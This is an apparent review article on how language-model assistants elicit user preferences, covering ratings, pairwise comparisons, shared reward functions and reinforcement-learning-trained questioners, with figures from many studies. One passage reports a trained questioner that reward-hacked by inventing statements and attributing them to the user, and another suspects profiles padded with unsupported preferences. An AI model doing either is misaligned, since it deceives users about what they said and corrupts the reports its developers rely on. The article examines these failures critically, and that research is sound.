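| Open question | Thinks of a reply and writes it | Whatever the user mentions, including things nobody listed | A language model has to interpret the text |

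### Rating a named criterion

CAPE's questions are in effect ratings, because the user replies with a level for one criterion or says they don't mind. With six possible replies, a rating can provide up to log₂ 6 (about 2.6) bits, while a choice between two answers can provide at most 1 bit. The reply is also easy to use, since the level goes straight into the profile.

This works only if the user understands the label as the system uses it. A patient who reads "How much rigor do you want?" may think the question is about exercise. The system also needs a list of criteria before it can ask anything, and it can't learn about a preference that isn't on the list.

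People may also misjudge what matters to them. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, asked people to rank ten features of news articles by importance. The rankings predicted poorly which articles they preferred, and weights inferred from their choices did better. The rankings did worse partly because they don't show how much more one feature matters than the next. A rating from 1 to 5 keeps some of that information, so the result is only indirect evidence against ratings.

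### Choosing between two answers

A comparison requires no vocabulary. The patient can prefer the plain paragraph without knowing that the difference is called "register" or "technical depth". The usual way to interpret such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a reward r, a number for how much the user likes it:

P(user picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. The model therefore allows for people who sometimes pick the answer they like less.

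Suppose answer A scores 3 for technical detail and 1 for plainness, while B scores 1 and 3. The physical therapist weights detail at 0.8 and plainness at 0.2, so A's reward is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 and B's is 1.4. The difference is 1.2, so the therapist picks A with a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.2), or 77%. A patient with the opposite weights picks A 23% of the time.

If the assistant starts by considering both sets of weights equally likely, a pick of A raises the probability of the therapist's weights from 50% to 77%. A second such pick would raise it to 92%. One comparison here provides about 0.22 bits of information on average. A truthful reply to "Do you want a technical answer or a plain one?" would provide a full bit, enough to identify which weights the user has.

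A choice between two answers also doesn't show why the user made it. If A is both shorter and more technical, the therapist may have picked it for either quality. To tell which one mattered, the system needs further pairs, such as a short plain answer against a long technical one.

### Users as mixtures of shared reward functions

Learning a separate reward function for each person would take far too many comparisons. Two methods from 2025 avoid this by learning a small set of reward functions that all users share. One function might favor formal answers and another short ones. Each user then has a weight for each function, as in the example with detail and plainness:

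r_i(x, y) = Σ_j λ_ij · φ_j(x, y)

Here r_i is user i's reward for answer y to question x, φ_j is the j-th shared function and λ_ij is user i's weight on it. The system learns the shared functions once from many people's choices. For a new user, it estimates only the weights, using ordinary logistic regression with a handful of unknowns.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) require the weights in *LoRe* to be positive or zero and to add up to 1. They tested how often the method predicted which of two answers a new user would prefer. The pooled model in the table uses one reward function for everybody.

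| Data | Comparisons per new user | Pooled model, % correct | LoRe, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (most diverse simulated users) | 9 | 86.4 | 93.3 |
| Reddit summaries, 100 training comparisons per earlier user | 50 | 60.0 | 66.2 |
| Reddit summaries, 150 training comparisons per earlier user | 50 | 64.3 | 66.7 |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0 | 71.0 |

The simulated users suit the method because each user's preferences are defined as a weighted mix of ten reward models. On the Reddit summaries, which 40 human annotators judged, the lead shrank from 6.2 to 2.4 points when the models had more training data.

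The PRISM result is the most impressive, but it conflicts with the analysis by Chen and colleagues. Their pooled model was right 65.8% of the time on PRISM, so LoRe's ten-point lead may partly reflect a weak baseline. They also found individual weights unreliable, so it is surprising that four comparisons were enough.

The other method, PReF, allows negative weights. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, estimate that it needs 10 to 20 comparisons per user, though with simulated users five were enough to beat a pooled model. On a version of PRISM with simulated ratings, a judge model chose PReF's answers over generic ones 76.7% of the time after five comparisons, compared with 61.9% for answers that followed instructions the participants had written for themselves. This fits Ellis and Huang's finding that a few choices can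 predict preferences as well as a written prompt.

PReF also benefits from choosing its questions carefully. Fifteen chosen comparisons worked as well as more than 40 random ones, whereas careful selection barely helped CAPE. A likely reason is that two random answers may hardly differ in the respect where the user's preference is still unclear. PReF avoids this by generating two answers that differ as much as possible in that respect.

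In a study with 28 volunteers, PReF learned each person's weights from 15 comparisons. It then rewrote GPT-4o's answers to 15 other prompts to suit that person, and volunteers preferred the rewritten version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). The study didn't test answers tuned to the average volunteer. If most volunteers liked longer answers than GPT-4o's, they would also have preferred answers rewritten with one set of weights for everyone.

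Fifteen comparisons are also a lot to ask of a new user. Even at 57 words per answer, the median in PRISM, the user would have to read about 1,700 words. But both methods assume that a user's weights stay the same across tasks, so the user would have to do this only once. If preferences vary from task to task, as PrefDisco assumes, the weights would often be wrong.

### Learning from choices during a session

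*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* collects comparisons during normal use, without a separate interview. A simulated student asks a tutor 24 questions, and for each one the system shows answers in two of six teaching styles. The student gets help with every question and picks the better answer. The drawback is that, for every question, at least one of the two answers is in a style that isn't the student's favorite.

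The paper's method, CODuel, starts with no data about any student. After each session it updates a shared model of how preferences vary between students and uses that model as the starting point for the next student, so it doesn't need the complete profiles that CAPE learns from. As a safeguard, it relies on the shared model only while that model predicts earlier students' choices better than a model that learns about each student from scratch.

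*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* scores each method by the share of avoidable loss it removes. Showing random pairs scores 0, and always showing the student's two best styles for that question scores 100. The table gives results for three groups of 350 students.

| Method | Eight new profiles | Combined traits | Combined traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same two styles for everyone | 5 | 17 | 22 |
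| Learning about each student from scratch | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best two styles for each student, known in advance | 76 | 66 | 68 |

Giving everyone the same two styles does badly here, whereas the population average did well in CAPE's tests. An average level of detail can be a reasonable compromise, but a rigorous proof can't be averaged with a series of guiding questions. The simulated students' profiles were also written to differ in style, so the result doesn't show how much real students differ.

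Information from other students accounts for much of CODuel's advantage. By the last quarter of the run, its avoidable loss per student was 27% to 31% lower than without that information. When simulated students had nothing in common, using the shared model without the safeguard increased the loss by 13%. Planning which pair would be most informative made almost no difference, perhaps because six styles allow only 15 pairs.

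### An interview followed by choices

A system can also start with an open conversation and continue with comparisons. Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, did this for people choosing a home. A language model interviews the user about firm limits, such as the highest acceptable rent, and ranks 12 features by importance. The system turns the ranking into weights and uses them to simulate five choices between homes as a starting point. It then asks the user to make 25 choices themselves.

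The test used listings from Madrid, and a language model played the users. The table shows how often the system put two homes in the right order after all the choices, for three ways of setting the starting weights.

| Starting weights | Correct order, % |
|---|---|
| Language model states the weights directly after the interview | 48.8 |
| Same weights for everyone, written by hand | 60.5 |
| Language model ranks features after the interview, and the system draws random weights based on the ranks | 61.3 |

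Eichelbeck and colleagues report in their abstract that the ranking method achieves "25% better pairwise accuracy". That figure matches the comparison with directly stated weights. Compared with using the same weights for everyone, the interview improved accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, well within the 2.4-point margin of error. They suggest that the fixed weights did well because they favored a low price, which all four simulated personas probably wanted.

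The formula for the random weights may also explain the small gain. It centers every weight on zero, so a high rank makes a feature likely to matter a lot but doesn't determine whether the model assumes the user wants more or less of it. A user who says rent matters most could start with a weight that favors expensive homes. Using the interview to set the direction too would be an easy improvement to test.

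Even the best version was right only 61% of the time after 25 choices, compared with 50% for guessing, so comparisons alone are a slow way to learn about 12 features.

Combining ratings and comparisons may still help. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, which lets one model learn from both. In a simple setting with a fixed budget, collecting both gave more accurate results than collecting either alone. The ratings were for whole items rather than named criteria, but an assistant could similarly ask about brevity directly and show two samples to learn which tone the user prefers.

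### Open questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE) in a 2023 study in which GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes. The study compared three kinds of interview, in which GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for people to judge, such as an article they might want to read. About 20 to 30 people tried each kind on each of three subjects: reading interests, the ethics of stealing bread, and what counts as a valid email address.

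The study measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to the person's real answers on new cases, and how quickly this rose during the interview. Yes-or-no questions beat the participants' own written descriptions on all three subjects, although the difference for stealing bread could have been due to chance. Open questions did particularly well for articles, where they clearly beat having people label existing articles, perhaps because a person's interests are hard to list in advance. When asked about online communities, one participant named specific forums that a list of topics might have missed.

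The interviews also showed why written descriptions fall short. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". People who wrote descriptions of their reading interests rated the descriptions' coverage at 5.3 out of 7, then lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. Li, Tamkin and colleagues also looked for signs that the interviews had changed people's preferences and found none.

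Open questions take more effort to answer. *ProCompNav* (2026), a study of robots that search for an object a user has requested, timed 20 people answering open and yes-or-no questions. The median time was 9.25 seconds for an open question and 2.69 seconds for a yes-or-no question, and all 20 people preferred yes-or-no questions. Most replies to the open questions were very short. Of those in Korean, 89% had at most three words, while the study's simulated users wrote at length. Simulations with such users could therefore make open questions look more informative than they are. The times may not apply to questions about how an explanation should read, which are harder to answer than a robot's questions about an object.

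The other difficulty is turning a reply into numbers. If the patient writes "I just want to get back to gardening", they might want simple steps, a quick recovery plan or advice on lifting. GATE leaves the interpretation to the language model, which keeps no explicit record of how certain each inferred preference is.

### Attaching probabilities to questions in plain language

Handa and colleagues tried to keep the conversation natural while giving the system such a record. Their method, OPEN, works in these steps:

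1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them.
2. A probability model starts with a wide range of possible weights for each feature, widest for those that GPT-4 ranked highest.
3. The model considers questions that offer two options with two features each, and picks the one with the highest information gain. There are 990 such pairs.
4. GPT-4 turns the chosen pair into an ordinary question, with an invented example article for each option.
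5. The user picks an option, and the Bradley-Terry formula updates the weights.

About 40 people tried each of six versions for five minutes, then chose one from each of 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. Given the same questions and replies, the probability model predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did. It also asked better comparison questions than GPT-4 alone. When people had to interpret the list of features themselves, without GPT-4's wording and examples, the predictions were much worse. This supports the worry about bare labels and suggests that a sample beside each label would help.

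The study also compared open questions directly with pairwise comparisons, using GPT-4 to make the predictions in both cases. Open questions did far better. OPEN did better still, but only because its predictions came from its probability model, which can't process open replies. Combining open questions with an explicit probability model might therefore work best, but Handa and colleagues leave that to future work.

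Open questions from an unaided language model also had problems. One participant said that the chatbot seemed to have "its own 'agenda'", and another said that it kept asking the same thing. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024) describes a similar case in which GPT-3.5 got a positive reply, asked a narrower question on the same point, and then repeated that question.

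*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for a list of features. The method prompts a language model for many different guesses about what the user has in mind, and discards any that conflict with an earlier reply, since even GPT-4o often made such guesses. The model then proposes multiple-choice questions and estimates how someone would answer each one if each guess were true.

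The method picks the question with the highest information gain. One illustration uses the game 20 Questions, where the goal is to identify a famous person. The answer to whether the person is European has an uncertainty of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the person's identity were known, so the gain is 0.80 bits. The answer to whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has an uncertainty of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain because a name hardly helps to answer that, so the gain is 0.01 bits.

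Across several models and kinds of target, this raised the success rate in 20 Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with leaving the model's questions unconstrained. The game has one right answer and clear replies, so it is easier than learning preferences about style. Choudhury and colleagues also report improvements in recommending films, which is closer to what an assistant has to do.

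*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) combines plain-language guesses about the user with comparisons between answers. It keeps five weighted descriptions of the user, such as a preference for concise implementation details. After each choice, a language model scores the answers according to each description, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives more weight to descriptions that predicted the choice. For 50 PRISM participants, it predicted 61% of choices after 20 turns, compared with 54% for the best alternative. By 20 turns the user is no longer new, but the method has the advantage that developers and users can read the descriptions, unlike a list of learned weights.

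### Where the list of criteria comes from

Language models can list criteria before a user answers any questions. PrefDisco's criteria came from models given a persona and a problem, and OPEN's came from a short description of the subject. This requires no user data, but the list contains only what the model predicts people will care about.

A system can also start from people's choices and name the criteria afterward. Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the answers that scored highest and lowest on each learned dimension and asked it for a label. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to some of the seven attributes the researchers had used to create the simulated users. With real people, researchers have no such list to check the labels against, and a dimension may mix several qualities that no short label describes.

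A criterion's name alone isn't enough to score an answer, so the process in *From Weights to Words* (2026) also produces labels for both ends of the scale, scoring guidance and examples. A language model then compares each option with others about 30 times per criterion, judging every pair in both orders and discarding inconsistent results. Asking the model for a score from 0 to 5 is faster, but its standard can drift from one option to the next. People face a similar trade-off between ratings and comparisons.

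Free text can also supply criteria. In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, a language model turned written descriptions of users' preferences into a short table of features that kept most of the information useful for prediction. An assistant could process open replies the same way and add any new criterion to its list for later users.

None of this shows that a list covers what real users care about. OPEN's list stays fixed during the conversation, and Handa and colleagues suggest letting it grow when the model can't explain someone's choices. A simple test would be to have people rate every criterion on a list, then ask them an open question and count how often they mention something new. PrefDisco's passive user is unsuitable for this test because it volunteers nothing.

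## Training a language model to ask

CAPE relies on a separate probability model to choose its questions. Developers can instead train the language model itself to ask, by letting it practice on simulated users and rewarding conversations that lead to good answers. Bose and colleagues trained such a questioner to compare with CAPE. They started from Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, and used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. One round of training works like this:

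1. The questioner receives a task and a list of criteria with descriptions. It holds eight separate conversations about the task, presumably with the same simulated user, and asks five questions in each.
2. It writes a profile after each conversation, and the solver's answer based on that profile gets a PrefAlign score.
3. GRPO compares each score with the average of the eight. It makes the questioner more likely to repeat what it wrote in conversations that scored above average, and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the others.

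The size of each change depends on the conversation's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation)

Here r_i is the score of conversation i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. In an invented example, suppose a group of four conversations with the physical therapist score 4.4, 3.6, 3.6 and 3.6. The first has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. The first scored higher because the questioner asked about rigor, but the questioner also asked about humor, which the therapist doesn't care about. Both questions get the same advantage of about 1.7, so training makes both more likely.

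Over many groups, though, the question about humor will appear in poor conversations about as often as in good ones, so the errors tend to cancel out.

GRPO also learns only from differences within a group. If the questioner starts asking the same questions every time, all eight conversations look alike, and their scores differ mostly because of chance variation in the solver and the judge. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies these differences. A small bonus for varied output is meant to prevent this, but the results suggest it didn't.

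### The same questions for everyone

Training raised the questioner's share of the oracle gain from 18–31% to 55–76%, depending on the benchmark. But the trained questioner's adaptivity was only 0–28%, and on AIME it asked every user the same questions.

A fixed list of questions can still work well. On AIME, the questioner scored two points above the population average. Bose and colleagues suggest that memorized questions work where the same criteria recur across problems. The questioner scored 71% to 76% on the two benchmarks where the overlap was 5% to 8%, and 55% to 71% on the two where it was 3%. These scores fit their explanation, but four benchmarks are too few to rule out others.

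Bose and colleagues illustrate the problem with eight users who have different profiles, including a violin maker, a teacher, a doctor and a student, but bring the same psychiatric case. The questioner asked all eight about hands-on verification, then storytelling, then error prevention. In each conversation, the user answered four of the five questions by saying they had no strong preference. Bose and colleagues write that none of the questions matched any user's preferences, but their table shows that one user, an inspector named Tomoko, wanted error prevention.

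This example is weaker evidence that the questioner failed to adapt than it seems. None of the eight users had a preference about hands-on verification or storytelling, so they should all have answered the first two questions the same way. Even a perfectly adaptive assistant would then have asked them all the same third question. The example does show that the questioner chose poor questions. The adaptivity scores are better evidence that it ignored the answers, because they count only users who answered differently.

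It's also hard to see how a questioner that learned so little could achieve 71% of the oracle gain on this benchmark. These eight conversations may be unusually bad, or training may have taught the model to add popular preferences to every profile, despite instructions to report only what it had evidence for. A profile scores well if it leads to a good answer, whether or not the user said anything to support it. Bose and colleagues don't report the profiles, so we can't tell whether this happened.

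Bose and colleagues also trained two variants. One received no list of criteria and had to make up its own questions. It opened every conversation by asking how the user would like information presented, then asked about things like real-world examples and technical terms. They count this as a failure because the questions were generic. But they had removed the most common criteria from the data, so generic questions were unlikely to help. With real users, such questions might be a sensible way to start.

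The other variant had the list and practiced on a more talkative user, who added a sentence or two to each answer. It learned to make up statements and attribute them to the user. It told the violin maker, "You also mentioned you prefer auditory repetition", and claimed that he had mentioned knowing about complications of blood transfusions. He had said neither, and transfusions have nothing to do with the case. The simulated user never objected, and either said he had no preference or answered as if the claim were true.

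Bose and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. But they don't report scores for this variant, and four of the violin maker's five replies contained no useful information, so the inventions may not have raised the score and may just be a habit that training never penalized. PrefAlign scores only the final answer, so a false claim in a question doesn't lower the score if the user plays along. A simulated user who corrected false claims would probably discourage them, as would a judge that read the whole conversation.

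### Does reinforcement learning need exponentially many conversations?

Bose and colleagues argue that the questioner's problems were to be expected. They claim that training with one score per conversation requires exponentially more conversations as the question budget T grows, while the number of profiles needed to learn from complete profiles doesn't depend on T.

Bose and colleagues count 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 possible orders for five questions drawn from 20 criteria, though the experiments used only 15 criteria. They say that reinforcement learning has to explore "a substantial fraction" of these sequences to find out which work for which users.

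That would be true if the learner treated every sequence as unrelated to the others. But the order of the questions doesn't affect what the assistant knows at the end, so there are only 15,504 different sets of five. The sets also overlap. If asking about storytelling rarely helps, every set that includes it is less valuable, and a learner that generalizes can apply that lesson to all of them at once.

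In the simplest case, each question raises the expected score by a fixed amount, whatever else the assistant asks. Twenty numbers then determine the value of all 1,860,480 sequences. In 400 conversations with random questions, each question would appear in about 100 and be absent from about 300. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, comparing the two groups would estimate each question's effect with a standard error of about 0.06. A good questioner has to learn more than 20 numbers, because real preferences interact and it must also respond to the answers. A simple rule that adjusted its score for each possible next question according to each earlier reply would have 20 × 6 × 19 = 2,280 numbers, still far fewer than the number of sequences.

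The exponential claim holds in some cases, such as when only one sequence of five questions earns any reward, because no learner could do much better than trying them all. PrefAlign instead gives an answer credit for each preference it matches.

The theory that Bose and colleagues cite doesn't establish the claim either. They say that the standard lower bounds grow polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps. They get exponential growth by counting every possible history as a separate state, and 20 criteria with six possible replies allow up to 120^5, or about 25 billion, histories. They acknowledge that a language model doesn't store a separate value for each history, but their formula for this case contains an unspecified function for the complexity of the policy, and its only explicit dependence on the budget is T².

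*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* also gives direct evidence that one score can be enough. It trained Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size, to ask about details missing from a request for an image. Each request had between one and 15 details hidden, and the model could ask one question per hidden detail. Its only reward was the share of hidden details in the final description. Training used 290 requests and at most 76,800 conversations, and it raised the share of details recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the model couldn't ask questions, training made almost no difference, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses.

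The improvement held when 76 people used the trained and untrained models to recreate a picture. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9, and the final images were closer to the originals. These users were reporting details of a picture they could see, which is easier than reporting preferences about an explanation. Even so, the study is hard to reconcile with a need for exponentially many conversations.

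### The missing comparison

If the number of conversations doesn't explain why the trained questioner did worse than CAPE, other differences between the two systems might. CAPE is a small regression that learns from the level each user wants on each criterion, and it fills in every criterion. The questioner is a language model that learns from a single score and is supposed to leave most criteria blank.

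Bose and colleagues recognize this. The test they suggest for planning ahead, which they haven't run, would be a fairer comparison. Reinforcement learning would train only the choice of questions, and CAPE's belief model would stay fixed. The reward after each question could be the information gained or the predicted improvement in PrefAlign. Random questions already do nearly as well as CAPE's best rule, so the trained policy would probably score about the same as CAPE unless planning several questions ahead mattered.

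An easier test would be to use CAPE's regression to predict the rest of the profile from the five answers the trained questioner collects. If the gap comes mainly from the criteria the questioner leaves blank, most of it should disappear.

### A reward for each question

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from the game of 20 Questions. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained small models to identify a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. After each reply, their method checks how probable the model now considers the right word. The reward for the question is the change in the logarithm of that probability:

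reward_t = log b_t − log b_(t−1)

Here b_t is the probability after question t. If a reply raises it from 1% to 4%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. If the probability falls, the reward is zero, and winning the game earns an additional reward. GRPO then compares questions turn by turn instead of giving every question in a game the same advantage. The table shows the percentage of games won with words that the models hadn't seen in training.

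| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | One score per game | Reward per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 10.0 | 16.5 | 24.8 |
| 4 billion parameters | 13.3 | 24.4 | 33.7 |

Both models improved with just one score per game, and rewarding each question roughly doubled the improvement. This supports the milder version of Bose and colleagues' argument, that a single score makes learning slower and less effective. The skill also carried over to a test in which the model asks a simulated user about their background and preferences before answering. On this test, training with a reward for each question led to scores up to 15% higher than those of existing methods.

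The weight on the new reward has to be chosen carefully, because training collapsed when Auzina and colleagues set it to 0.5 instead of 0.1. The method also needs a known right answer. For preferences, that could be the user's true profile, which is available only for simulated users.

*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) rewards a question for its expected information gain, whatever the reply turns out to be. This makes the reward less dependent on luck. If a model first asks whether the animal is a penguin, and it happens to be one, the method of Auzina and colleagues gives a large reward for a poor question. On average the two rewards agree, as long as the model's probabilities are accurate and falls in its belief in the correct answer count as well as rises.

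Hartmann and colleagues' method more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model, but a 14-billion-parameter model gained only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The smaller gains suggest that such training may matter less for models that already ask reasonable questions, though two model sizes don't establish a trend.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) comes closer to the test that Bose and colleagues propose. It describes a questioner that gathers findings about a patient while a probability model tracks the hidden clinical state. The training reward combines the final result with the drop in entropy after each finding, so a repeated question earns no extra reward. The questioner may still ask too few questions if the drop in entropy has too little weight in the reward, or too many if it has too much. The same choice of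 weight would arise with preferences, where extra questions take up the user's time.

### Judging a reply by where the conversation leads

CollabLLM gives each reply its own reward without measuring information at all. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, start from the observation that developers usually train assistants on single replies. A question looks unhelpful by that standard, because its benefit comes later. Their method therefore has a simulated user continue the conversation from each candidate reply, and scores the result:

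reward(reply) = E[ task success − length penalty + interactivity ]

The expectation averages over possible continuations. The length penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a maximum of 1, and a judge model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. Because the continuations all start from the same reply, their average score gives information about that particular reply. The simulation covers only the next few turns to save computation.

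Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways. The table compares the original model, the same model with a prompt that encourages questions, and the version trained by direct preference optimization (DPO) during live simulations. DPO makes a model more likely to write the better of two replies.

| Measure | Untrained | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
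| Code that passes its tests, % | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Correct mathematics answers, % | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Interactivity when editing documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The 18.5% higher task performance reported in the abstract is the average relative improvement over the prompted model; the absolute gains were 1.8 to 4 points. Interactivity rose much more, but it was also part of the reward. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

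In CAPE's tests, CollabLLM achieved only 20% to 26% of the oracle gain, about the same as the untrained questioner. Its training covered documents, code and mathematics, and didn't reward it for finding out how someone wanted an explanation written. General conversational skill evidently isn't enough to find the few criteria that matter to a user.

### Rewarding certainty about a recommendation

A judge may rate a question as engaging even if the answer reveals little. Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Be Sure*, replace that judgment with a measure of information for film recommendations. Before and after each exchange, the model writes five lists of five films for the user. The method then calculates the entropy of the listed films, with more weight on the top positions, and rewards the reply according to how much the entropy fell.

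If we ignore the weights, 25 different films would have an entropy of log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. If the model listed the same five films every time, the entropy would be log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. An exchange that took the model from the first case to the second would score the difference, 2.32. In one real example, two replies to a request for a comedy got similar interactivity ratings, 0.9 and 0.8, but reduced the entropy by 1.73 and 0.73 bits.

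Bai and colleagues used DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same pairs of replies with each reward. The table shows how often the model recommended the right film to a simulated user within five turns.

| Reward | INSPIRED dataset, % | ReDial dataset, % |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 21.5 | 25.4 |
| CollabLLM's reward | 26.6 | 30.0 |
| Entropy reduction after one exchange | 27.9 | 31.6 |
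| Entropy reduction by the end of the conversation | 27.0 | 32.8 |

The entropy reward's advantage over CollabLLM's reward is small. INSPIRED has only 99 test conversations, so a lead of 1.3 points amounts to about one conversation. The lead on ReDial is more convincing because ReDial has over 1,000 test conversations and the results varied little between runs. The entropy reward did at least as well even though, unlike CollabLLM's reward, it doesn't use the right film.

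However, this reward measures confidence, and a model can become confident about the wrong films. If a user mentions one superhero film and the model then lists only superhero films, the entropy falls whether or not the user wants more of them. An assistant trained this way to ask users what kind of answers they prefer could learn to rely on stereotypes, so developers would need to check its predictions against what users want.

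### Learning to restore a profile

Developers can also train a model without rewards by showing it which question to ask. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) adapts an idea from image generators that learn to remove noise from a picture. The researchers take a complete profile of a film viewer, remove it piece by piece, and train a model to ask the questions that would restore it.

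A large model, Gemini 2.0, first sorts the profile from general to specific and writes a question for each part. The method then removes the parts one at a time, starting with the most specific. In one example, it removes the viewer's limited interest in animated musicals, then the favorite directors, then the type of humor, and finally the genres. Each step gives a training example that pairs what remains of the profile with the question about the part just removed. The model learns from these examples to build a profile in the opposite order, asking about genres when the profile is empty and about directors once it includes genres and type of humor.

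After training on these examples, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model could ask a simulated user up to ten questions. The overlap between the profile it assembled and the true one rose from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE, a measure of shared words, and from 0.28 to 0.49 on BLEU, a similar measure. The model learned to begin with broad topics such as genre and decade, and to ask about special effects and atmosphere later.

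Each question in this method has its own target, so there is no need to divide one score among several questions. But the targets follow the order Gemini considered natural, and nobody checked whether that order reveals the most in the fewest questions. Every training question also concerns something in the user's profile, so the model gets no practice at avoiding topics the user doesn't care about, which was the main difficulty in CAPE's data. Word overlap is also only a rough guide to whether the resulting recommendations would be better.

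### Larger models, and knowing when to stop

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, trained two models with 27 billion. They removed information from 4,930 detailed requests that users had sent to a commercial assistant. For example, a request to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became a request to "work on this article". The removed information included facts about the task as well as preferences such as format and focus.

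The method maps out possible conversations before training begins. At each point, another model, GLM-5.1, proposes several questions and a simulated user answers them. If two conversations have revealed the same information in a different order, the method merges them, which avoids much of the repetition that would come from treating each order separately. Each question then gets a reward based on the details it reveals immediately and how well the conversations that follow it turn out. Training compares questions asked at the same point, so a useful question no longer gets the same score as a useless one.

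Before training, Qwen3.5-27B asked a question for about 2% of the incomplete requests. After training, it asked one for 88% to 91% of them, but for only about 5% of the complete requests. Its score for how well its answers covered the user's needs rose from 0.49 to 0.64 out of 1 when the request was unclear about the goal, and from 0.38 to 0.67 when the request also lacked details. Results for Gemma3-27B were similar.

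Training only to imitate the best conversations on the map produced scores of 0.60 and 0.63, so the more elaborate rewards account for a small part of the gain. GLM-5.1 also had access to the missing information when it proposed questions, and the training teaches the smaller model to reproduce those questions, with more weight on the better ones. Zhang and colleagues didn't test GRPO with a single score, so their results don't show whether a 27-billion-parameter model would develop the same habits as the Llama questioner.

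Models trained to ask questions still have difficulty deciding when to stop. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested models that had to work out which object a user meant. In conversations that needed two questions, a model trained with GRPO stopped at the right time and answered correctly in 66% of cases, compared with 86% for a model trained on examples. In conversations that needed three, the figures fell to 25% and 48%.

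The image questioner in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* had a similar problem. When it could decide how many questions to ask, it usually asked too few, and the share of missing details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower. It hadn't been trained to make this decision, because the number of questions was fixed during training. The Llama questioner in CAPE's tests always had to ask five questions, so it never made this decision.

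## What assistants do when told to find out preferences first

Most people use general assistants that developers haven't trained specifically to ask about preferences. A developer can still instruct such a model to find out what the user wants before it answers. With PrefDisco, Li and colleagues were the first to measure broadly how well this works. They tested seven models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released in 2024 and 2025. All 21 models are now well behind the best ones.

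For every pairing of a user and a problem, each model wrote a generic answer, an elicited answer (after questioning a passive user) and an oracle answer. Averaging the results for each of the 21 models on each of the ten tasks gives 210 averages. In 61 of them (29%), the elicited answers matched users' preferences less well than the generic ones. The paper's abstract describes this as 29% of "naive personalization attempts", but each attempt in that count is an average over about 1,000 pairings, so the figure doesn't show how often a single conversation left a user worse off. Even when a model's average improved, many users could still have received a worse answer.

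The middle column of the table shows the 21 models' average share of the oracle gain. The last column shows how many models did worse after asking.

| Task | Average share of the oracle gain, % | Models below their generic answer |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.9 | 5 |
| SocialIQA (social reasoning) | 10.1 | 4 |
| MascQA (materials science) | 9.5 | 6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 9.4 | 5 |
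| MedQA (medicine) | 7.8 | 5 |
| ScienceQA | 6.9 | 3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 6.3 | 6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 4.5 | 6 |
| MATH-500 | 1.9 | 10 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.2 | 11 |

The average over all 210 results is about 7%, and only five of them are above 30%. This is a more serious problem than the 29%, because it means that asking usually achieved little even when it did no harm. (Extreme values, such as −50% for OpenAI's o3 on LogiQA, affect these averages.)

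Li and colleagues report that personalization goes wrong in mathematics and works in social reasoning. The table only partly supports this. Asking questions had almost no effect on MATH-500, but the highest average is on AIME, a much harder mathematics benchmark.

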